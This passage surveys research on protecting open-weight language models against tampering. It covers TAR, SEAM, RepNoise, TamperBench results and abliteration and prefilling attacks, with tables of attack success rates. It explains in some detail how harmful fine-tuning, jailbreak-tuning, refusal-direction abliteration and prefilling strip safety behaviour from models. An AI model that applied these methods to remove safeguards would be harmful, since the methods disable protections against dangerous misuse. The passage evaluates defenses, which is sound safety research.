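A model with a single weight w shows why resistance may depend on the length of the attack. Suppose the model is safe at w = 0 and harmful at w = 1, and each attack step halves the distance to 1. To end at 0, the model has to start at -1 for a one-step attack, -3 for two steps and -1,023 for ten, and a longer attack still succeeds from any of these points. A real network has many weights, so TAR may find weight values from which harmful training makes little progress, but resisting a 64-step attack doesn't guarantee resisting a 1,000-step one.

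Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject. The table shows WMDP accuracy, averaged over the attacks:

| Subject | Undefended | RMU, before attack | After | TAR, before attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

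TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 points. It was much less effective at protecting refusal than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the MT-Bench score for conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

An average over attacks can hide complete failures. If 21 of the 26 biology attacks had left accuracy at 28% and the other five had raised it to 65%, the average would still be about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues do report that TAR was unevenly robust to LoRA-style attacks and to some training settings not included in its training.

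### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, let the attacker train the model but try to make that training ruin it. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful replies and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. Their method, SEAM, minimizes

L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine term pushes the gradient of the harmful loss, g_a, and the gradient of the loss on ordinary text, g_b, toward opposite directions. An attacker's step of -s g_a changes the loss on ordinary text by about -s g_a^T g_b, which is positive if the gradients oppose each other. For example, g_a = (3, 4) and g_b = (-4, -3) have a cosine of -24/25 = -0.96. A step with s = 0.01 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 and raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.24.

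L_unlearn makes harmful replies less likely from the start, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and without it the model's general ability fell almost to the level of random guessing. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, attacks no longer reduced general ability, so that term causes the collapse. The term's exact gradient would require second derivatives of the whole network, so SEAM estimates it by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

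SEAM had little effect on Llama-2 7B before an attack. The average score on four general tests went from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model learned harmless new tasks about as well as before. Wang and colleagues then attacked it with kinds of harmful material that SEAM had not trained on, at five strengths:

| Attack strength | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
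| No attack | 5.0% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 1 (mildest) | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Elsewhere in the paper, a model counts as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. By that standard, the mildest attack in the table narrowly succeeded, but it damaged the defended model much less than the undefended one.

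The trap is also incomplete. SEAM trains the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses to oppose each other near the released weights, but they can change as an attacker moves away. Even at a cosine of -0.96, some directions lower the harmful loss without raising the ordinary loss, though in the example the best of them works only about 28% as fast as steepest descent. Wang and colleagues also tried attacks that mixed harmful data with ordinary data. With 20% harmful data, harmfulness reached 76.6% for the undefended model and 9.5% for SEAM. SEAM's general ability barely changed, so its resistance here evidently didn't depend on the model collapsing. These results don't show whether an attack designed to preserve general ability could get around SEAM.

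### The dispute over durability

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much fine-tuning such defenses can survive. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then showed that small changes to the tests could make both TAR and an earlier defense, RepNoise, fail. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps.

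RepNoise trains a model's activations on harmful text to resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code presented the examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack five times with the same released model, data and settings, changing only the random seed and the order of the examples, and the defense failed in some runs.

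Results also changed with the training software, small adjustments to the attack, and the format of the test prompts. Qi and colleagues therefore ask developers to state precisely which attacks a defense is meant to withstand. They compare this with burglary ratings for safes. One such rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A defense that fails in the worst case may still make some attacks require more effort.

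### TamperBench

Standard tests could settle such disputes, but developers of open-weight models rarely publish any. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have been tested against adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters under a common procedure. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses, including TAR, circuit breakers and ReFAT. The nine attacks were:

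- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless text, to represent accidental damage
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful examples
- fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which add a jailbreak cue to every harmful training example
- an embedding attack, which optimizes vectors at the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged

For each model and fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. Searching settings for the embedding attack would have taken too much compute, so it ran with one combination. StrongREJECT scored each attacked model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Hossain and colleagues measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. They discarded every run in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score and reported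 the most harmful of the remaining runs.

Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. One form of jailbreak-tuning, which presents harmful answers as educational, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on harmless text also made models more harmful.

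In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no more resistant to tampering. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. The smallest models scored lower mainly because their harmful answers were less specific and convincing. Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base refused about equally often, but the 0.6B model averaged 0.76 under the harmful attacks and the 8B model averaged 0.84.

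Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect on harmfulness after attack. It lowered harmfulness in the Qwen3 models and raised it in the Llama models, whose answers became more detailed but not more frequent.

### How the defended models did

Of the five published defenses, only TAR clearly lowered the worst-case score, from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model and about 0.10 for guessing. Part of the loss came from formatting, because 22% of its replies gave no answer letter. When a language model graded the replies by their content instead, the score rose only to 0.24.

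After the harmful attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. TAR's benefit was larger under a second StrongREJECT judge, a small model trained for the task, which gave average harmfulness scores of 0.41 with TAR and 0.76 without a defense. The measured benefit therefore depends heavily on the judge, and some of it may come from the model being less able to write a useful harmful answer.

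ReFAT trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is ablated. After these fine-tuning attacks, a model trained this way refused about as often as an undefended one, so learning to refuse without that direction evidently didn't make it resistant to fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to each of three 8-billion-parameter models. Four of the defenses, including Booster, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models. Their own version of TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two more defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, yet attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

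Some defenses helped against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps of LoRA training on data that was only 2% harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR against this attack, then searched for the best attack on the defended models. Tuned Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Tuned TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full LoRA attack, every tuned and untuned version still scored at least 0.82.

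The weaker attack resembles what might happen on a fine-tuning service if a little harmful material gets past the provider's filters. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B suggests a defense could be useful there, even though it offers almost no protection once the weights are public.

### Why the search and the ability limit change the result

An attacker needs only one combination of settings that works. If a defense stopped 95% of combinations, 40 independent random tries would still include at least one success 87% of the time (1 - 0.95^40). A guided search should do better. A developer who tests a few fixed attacks can therefore report that a defense is durable even though it fails once someone tunes the attack to it.

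Without the ability limit, the search can instead overstate the danger. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the highest harmfulness score, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It complied with dangerous requests but had probably lost much of the knowledge needed to answer them usefully.

The limit also determines what counts as success for a defense like SEAM, which is supposed to leave the attacker with a broken model. A test that measured only compliance could miss that effect. *TamperBench* didn't include SEAM, so it is unclear whether an equally thorough search would find settings that restore harmful behavior without breaking the model.

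A limit relative to the defended model doesn't count ability that the defense has already destroyed. It is also imprecise for weak models. A score of 0.18 on 560 questions is about 101 correct answers, so the limit allows a loss of about ten. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, so it is uncertain which attacks on the TAR model really stayed within the limit.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

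TAR and SEAM both defend a model against gradient descent on harmful data. Abliteration doesn't use gradient descent, so it never follows the harmful gradient that SEAM turns against the attacker. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether abliteration gets past these defenses. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because someone who runs a model can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

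Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. They then tried abliteration and prefilling, which starts the model's reply with a few agreeable words. Prefilling exploits the fact that chat models usually refuse in their first few tokens. These are the attack success rates on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests:

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
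|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

Prefilling worked better on some smaller models. On its own, it raised the success rate against a small Qwen model with SEAM from 1% to 34%. Against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, abliteration alone succeeded 41% of the time, and adding prefilling raised this to 80%. Kuo and colleagues used the same opening for every request, so openings tailored to each request might work better.

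TAR's resistance to abliteration also varied by model family. Among models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, abliteration succeeded 16% of the time on Llama, 26% on Qwen and 76% on Gemma. These versions of TAR were trained against simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original work, so the results may understate how well the method can work.

### Counting the best of 96 attempts

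The abliteration figures combine results from 96 edited models. Kuo and colleagues edited each of the 32 layers separately, at three strengths, and counted a request as a success if at least one of the edited models gave a harmful answer. The model without an attack got only one attempt per request.

They also measured success with fewer attempts. In some cases they picked the edited models at random, and in others they picked those that had done best on a separate set of requests:

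| Edited models tried on each BeaverTails request | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, picked at random | 4% | 5% |
| 1, picked on separate requests | 58% | 6% |
| 10, picked on separate requests | 70% | 15% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

Against SEAM, a single well-chosen edit achieved most of the full success rate, so the conclusion that abliteration defeats SEAM doesn't depend on how successes were counted. Against TAR, the best single edit succeeded 6% of the time, barely above the 5% without an attack. Some of TAR's 26% could also be judge error, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to mislabel a safe reply. If it labeled 0.3% of safe replies as harmful, with independent errors, 96 safe replies would produce at least one false success 25% of the time.

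The paper's figures for TAR on other test sets are inconsistent, even in its latest version. On HarmBench, abliteration's success rate is 33% in the main results but 77% in the table of smaller budgets, for what should be the same 96 attempts. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the two figures are 62% and 68%. The 77% fits better with the other HarmBench results, because 20 random attempts already reached 66%, and a best-of-96 rate shouldn't be lower than a best-of-20 rate. On BeaverTails, both tables show 26%.

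These results also don't set an upper limit on what abliteration can do to TAR. Kuo and colleagues edited one layer at a time, so other layers could still write along the refusal direction, whereas Arditi and colleagues had projected it out of every writing matrix. Kuo and colleagues also subtracted 1, 1.5 or 2 times the component along the refusal direction. Only the first is a pure projection, which sets the coefficient to zero. The other two reverse its sign, so subtracting twice the component turns a coefficient of 1.4 into -1.4.

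### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training and can be used after TAR or SEAM. ART finds the layer whose abliteration would make harmful replies most likely, and abliterates that layer in a copy of the model. It then calculates a weight change that would make those replies less likely in the copy and applies that change to the original weights, as TAR does with simulated fine-tuning. A second loss term preserves ordinary behavior.

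They describe the resulting reductions in attack success as 10–20%. The results on Gemma-3-1B varied more than that:

| Starting model | Abliteration, without ART | With ART | Abliteration and prefilling, without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 66% | 56% |

ART worked best on the model without another defense, where it lowered the success of abliteration by 44 points. That model was safer against abliteration than either model that combined ART with another defense. ART also reduced the success of prefilling to nearly zero, although its training didn't include that attack.

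The attacker estimated new refusal directions after ART, so the improvement doesn't come from the attacker using an outdated direction. But ART trains against edits to one layer, and the test attacks also edited one layer at a time. Projecting the direction out of every layer could be a more effective attack against ART.
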